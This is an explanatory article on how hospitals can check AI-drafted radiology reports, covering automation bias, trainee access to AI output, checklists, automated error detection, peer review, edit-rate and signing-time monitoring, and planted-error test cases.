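Reading with the draft open saves the most time. In one study in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, AI drafts cut the reading time for a chest X-ray from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Sensitivity for widening of the mediastinum, the central part of the chest, rose from 84.3% to 90.8%. The study's corresponding author worked for the company that developed the model. Readers may also search the image less. In the eye-tracking study by Khoobi and colleagues, readers' eyes jumped an average of 205 times across each X-ray when they wrote freely and 97 times when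 AI had filled in the template.

No published trial appears to have compared all three orders using full AI drafts. Looking at the images first and then editing the draft is probably the best default, because the radiologist still saves the typing and this order took no longer in the veterinary experiment. The software could keep the draft closed until the radiologist clicks "fracture" or "no fracture". In the wrist case, she would then have to record her own finding before reading the AI's "no fracture".

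### Hiding the AI from trainees

In its 2026 consultation draft, the Royal College of Radiologists gives two instructions that seem to conflict. It sets a standard that the AI analysis should be complete and available in the PACS before anyone starts interpreting the images, but in the section on training it says trainees should form their own interpretation before they see any AI output.

A hospital can follow both if the PACS stores the results and the viewer hides them until the trainee has finished a first reading. This requires the software to keep its marks in a separate layer instead of burning them into a copy of the image. Hiding results is also in tension with the college's first standard, that AI should not add to radiologists' workload, because revealing them takes an extra click and a second look at every scan.

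The college reserves this protection for trainees, mainly so that they learn to find abnormalities without help. The case for letting consultants look first is nearly as strong, because experienced readers in the NHS mammography experiment also missed more cancers when the AI had missed them. The college also warns radiologists about anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first answer they see.

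Hiding the AI for too long would also harm patients, because trainees have the most to gain from it. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, four trainees found 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without it, with almost no loss of specificity. The most experienced trainee, with two years of training, improved only slightly. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance.

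On a night shift, a sensible rule would be for the trainee to record her own findings before seeing the AI's, look again wherever they differ, and only then issue the preliminary report. If she still disagreed with the AI about something that could change treatment, she would call a senior colleague.

The hospital should keep the trainee's first answers. Otherwise, the consultant who reviews the report in the morning can't tell whether the trainee found the fracture or accepted the AI's finding. Automated teaching tools have the same problem. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting*, the language model GPT-4o compared trainees' drafts with the signed reports and gave feedback, which readers rated helpful 87% of the time. If AI had written those drafts, the feedback would have been on the AI's work instead of the trainees'.

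### What checklists and search training achieve

Checklists meant to catch omissions have had discouraging results with experienced readers. Much of the research concerns "satisfaction of search", in which a reader who has found one abnormality becomes less likely to report another. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (2006) tested whether a checklist would prevent this by having 20 people read 57 chest X-rays. In a follow-up, *The influence of a vocalized checklist on detection of multiple abnormalities*, Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues reported that the checklist had shown no benefit and noted that readers had to turn away from the image to use it.

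The follow-up removed that problem by having readers go through the checklist aloud. When the researchers added a lung nodule to an X-ray, readers still became much more reluctant to report the other abnormalities. Berbaum and colleagues concluded that a spoken checklist can help people, especially students, organise their search, but doesn't prevent satisfaction of search. An AI draft that correctly reports a nodule might have the same effect on a radiologist as finding it herself. If so, a checklist may not make her report a broken rib on the same X-ray.

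Many textbooks recommend searching every X-ray in a fixed order. *Systematic viewing in radiology* (Kok, Jarodzka and colleagues, 2015) tested this with 75 medical students. One group learned a fixed order, another learned to cover the whole image in any order, and the third learned to look at whatever caught their attention. The students who learned a fixed order did no better than those who looked at whatever caught their attention, and the students who tried to cover the whole image did worse than both.

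In a separate experiment, the same researchers tracked the eyes of radiologists and students as they viewed five normal chest X-rays. The radiologists looked at about 50% of the image and the students at 63%, but the radiologists correctly called 91% of the X-rays normal, compared with 75% for the students. Experts seem to know which areas they can skip. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, a review, describes another study in which students trained to search systematically looked at more of the image but interpreted it no better.

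Checklists seem to help some beginners. Kok, Abed and Robben (2017), in *Does the Use of a Checklist Help Medical Students*, randomly assigned 40 medical students to read 18 chest X-rays with or without a checklist. On the 13 X-rays with several abnormalities, students with the checklist found 50.1% of the abnormalities, and those without it found 41.9%. There was no clear difference on the other five X-rays, but five are too few to show much. Some students worried that an incomplete checklist could mislead them, for example if an item on rib fractures made them forget other rib problems.

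The closest test of a checklist for machine-written drafts comes from radiotherapy, where software can plan a patient's treatment and a physicist checks the plan. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) planted errors in half of the automatically generated plans.

| Reviewers | Errors found without the checklist | Errors found with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
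| Eight physicists | 27 of 40 (68%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Fourteen trainee physicists | 21 of 40 (53%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

The physicists always used the checklist in their second session, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Nealon and colleagues randomly assigned the trainees to use the checklist or not, but the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Reviewers said the checklist didn't lengthen their reviews. Most physicists found the original 90 items too many, so the researchers cut the list to 18 before giving it to the trainees.

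Nealon and colleagues built their checklist from an analysis of how this software fails, instead of listing everything a careful person might look at. That may be why it did better than the radiology checklists. But many of the planted errors, such as an incorrect dose or the wrong side of the body, are clear once a reviewer thinks to check for them, unlike a faint wrist fracture. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, working through a list of image features did not by itself change accuracy, which was 60.4% with and without the list.

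### A specimen checklist

A checklist for AI drafts should therefore be short and focus on the mistakes drafting software makes. The ten items in this specimen are adapted from published checklists and guidance. One source, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), advises sonographers to treat every automated measurement as preliminary until they have checked it on the image.

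| Before signing | Error it targets | Adapted from |
|---|---|---|
| The patient, date and side match the request and the images | Wrong patient; left and right swapped | Kok and colleagues |
| I searched the images before opening the draft | Following the draft's mistakes | Royal College of Radiologists, for trainees |
| I opened the earlier scans and checked every "new" or "unchanged" | Invented or incorrect comparison | Elnaeem |
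| I searched the areas where readers often miss things, and those the software doesn't cover | Missed finding | Kok and colleagues |
| I found every reported abnormality on the image | False finding | Elnaeem |
| Each measurement starts and ends in the right place | Wrong size | Elnaeem |
| I looked at everything the draft calls normal or absent | Missed finding behind a reassuring sentence | Kazemzadeh and Naderi |
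| The impression and follow-up advice match the findings | Contradiction; false finding left in the impression | Kazemzadeh and Naderi |
| I telephoned any urgent result and recorded who took the call | Correct finding that nobody acts on in time | Royal College of Radiologists |
| If I am still unsure, I have asked a colleague | Guess presented as a firm conclusion | Kok and colleagues |

Nobody has tested this list as a whole, and its sources support some items only in general terms. Each department would need to write its own version of the item on areas that readers often miss, because these depend on the scan. On a chest X-ray, they include the ribs, the tops of the lungs and the space behind the heart.

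Time is the main obstacle. At three seconds an item, the list would take 30 seconds. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, the median time to complete a chest X-ray report with an AI draft was 32 seconds. A hospital could keep the full list for CT and MRI and, for X-rays, use only the items on missed findings. It could also have software do some of the checking.

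### Automatic checks before signing

Software can easily detect an empty field or a report that mentions the left wrist when the request was for the right, but it has more difficulty detecting contradictions in prose. Kazemzadeh and Naderi's untested design includes checks for missing sections and contradictions.

The best figures come from a hospital in Wuhan. *RadCLARE* (Pan, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model trained on 1.4 million Chinese radiology reports to detect mistakes in the text. When a radiologist submits a report, the software checks it within a few seconds and shows a pop-up if it finds a problem. Two radiologists searched 1,000 reports for errors to create the answer key for a test.

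| Error | Found by the software |
|---|---|
| All types | 437 of 506 (86%) |
| Spelling | 273 of 310 (88%) |
| Left and right confused | 27 of 35 (77%) |
| Wrong unit of measurement | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Wrong type of scan | 38 of 45 (84%) |
| Finding impossible for the patient's sex | 21 of 24 (88%) |

The software also wrongly flagged 58 reports, or about 12% of those without an error. Before introducing it, Pan and colleagues found errors in 4.19% of reports. At these rates, the software would catch 362 errors in 10,000 routine reports and raise about 1,120 false alarms, so about three out of four alerts would be wrong.

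That estimate may be too pessimistic. If the 4.19% is the software's own count, the software can't have wrongly flagged 12% of routine reports, because the count would then be higher. The 1,000 test reports also contained far more errors than usual. The false-alarm rate in daily use is therefore unclear, but 44 of the 46 radiologists said they were satisfied, and they probably wouldn't have been if most pop-ups were wrong.

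After the hospital introduced the software, the share of reports with an error fell from 4.19% to 0.85%. Nearly all of that drop was in spelling mistakes. Confusion of left and right, which is much more dangerous, was already rare and fell from about 64 to 24 per 100,000 reports. There was no control group, so the software may not have caused all of the improvement.

Language models can also check whether the conclusion follows from the findings. In the study of trainees' breast reports, GPT-4o judged whether the BI-RADS category fitted the trainee's own description. It agreed with the consensus of senior radiologists in 90.4% of cases, but much of that agreement came from reports with nothing wrong. Its agreement was 0.62 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect.

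All these tools read only the report, so a draft that consistently calls a broken wrist normal would pass every check.

### Peer review and addenda

An audit has to go back to the images to find that kind of error. Many American departments do this with RADPEER, a scoring scale from the American College of Radiology. A radiologist reading a new scan looks at the patient's previous one and scores the colleague's report on it. A score of 1 means the reviewer agrees, a 2 is an understandable miss, and a 3 is something most radiologists should have caught. The reviewer adds "a" to a 2 or 3 if the difference is unlikely to matter to the patient, and "b" if it is likely to.

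RADPEER adds little work because the reviewer already has the old scan open, but it covers only patients who come back for another scan. If the radiologist had missed the woman's fracture and her wrist had healed without further treatment, no reviewer would have seen her X-ray. Reviewing a random sample of signed reports avoids this problem. For AI drafts, the reviewer should also record whether an error came from the draft or the radiologist, since a RADPEER score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

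The scores are also a weak measure of individual radiologists. If 4% of reports contain a discrepancy, an audit of 100 reports will find about four. A radiologist with eight discrepancies might be less careful, or just unlucky. Pooling the results for a whole department shows more clearly whether the drafts and reviews are getting better or worse.

Addenda are even easier to count, because the RIS already records them. But they include only the errors someone noticed later, which were probably a small minority of all errors at Northwestern. If a hospital starts to rely on AI drafts and its addenda fall by half, its reports may have improved, or its radiologists may be checking old scans less carefully.

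### Edit rates and signing times

A hospital can also monitor what happens to every draft. Mosaic Clinical Technologies counts the findings that radiologists keep and change. It tracks how long they take to sign, partly to detect over-reliance on the software.

A hospital auditing radiologists' edits should count only those that add, remove or reverse a finding or change the advice. Counting changed words is a poor method because it includes edits that only improve the wording. When GPT-4o compared 5,000 trainee drafts with the signed versions, the most common differences were unclear descriptions (35%) and inconsistent terminology (32%). In 28%, senior radiologists had added a key finding that the trainee had left out. GPT-4o could help sort the edits, since it agreed with senior radiologists in 90.5% of cases about whether the two versions differed in a significant finding.

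Even a careful count of important edits is ambiguous. Suppose two hospitals each look at 1,000 drafts, and the radiologists make no unnecessary changes.

| | Faulty drafts | Corrected | Edit rate | Faulty reports signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful readers | 20 | 16 | 1.6% | 4 |
| Poor software, careless readers | 80 | 16 | 1.6% | 64 |

The edit rates are identical, but the second hospital signs 16 times as many faulty reports. A falling edit rate is just as hard to interpret, because a software update could have improved the drafts or the radiologists could have become complacent.

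Comparing colleagues within one hospital is more informative. If radiologists read a similar mix of scans and the same software writes their drafts, those drafts should contain about the same share of errors. A radiologist who makes three important edits per 1,000 drafts while her colleagues make 16 is probably missing errors, although her colleagues could be making needless changes. The hospital should have someone reread a sample of her scans before drawing a conclusion.

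Signing times need similar care. In the study where the median report took 32 seconds, radiologists signed a quarter of normal chest X-rays in 8 seconds or less, so an alarm set at 10 seconds would go off for more than a quarter of them. Heart and chest specialists took a median of about 25 seconds per report, while radiologists from most other specialties took 63, so the fastest readers may be the most expert. A sudden drop in one person's usual time for the same type of scan is a better warning sign than any fixed limit. A long signing time is weak evidence of careful review, because the radiologist may have left the report open during a phone call.

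### Test cases with known errors

Edit rates are ambiguous because nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained. A hospital can solve this by adding old scans with well-established diagnoses to the reading list, paired with AI drafts in which staff have planted mistakes. The share of these mistakes that radiologists correct directly measures how well they review.

Nealon and colleagues planned something similar for radiotherapy. New users would check test plans, several with known errors, and would have to find every error before using the software on patients. Anyone who missed one would get more training, and the researchers would add any missing items to the checklist. This standard is demanding, because physicists with the checklist found 88% of errors, and a person who finds each error with that probability has only about a 53% chance of finding all of them in a set of five.

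Small tests can't reliably rank individual radiologists. If a radiologist corrects 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from about 58% to 92%. But if 20 radiologists each review 20 faulty drafts and correct 80% overall, the margin of error for the department is only about 4 percentage points. The hospital could repeat the test after each major software update to see whether its reviewers have become less careful.

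Most of the planted errors should be missed findings, because a test full of invented fractures would overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Staff should know that the programme exists but not which scans are tests, since people tend to look harder when they know they are being tested. Each test case takes time away from real patients, so a department might add only one or two per radiologist each month. The RIS must block the release of test cases after signing, so that a report with a deliberate mistake never reaches a patient's record.
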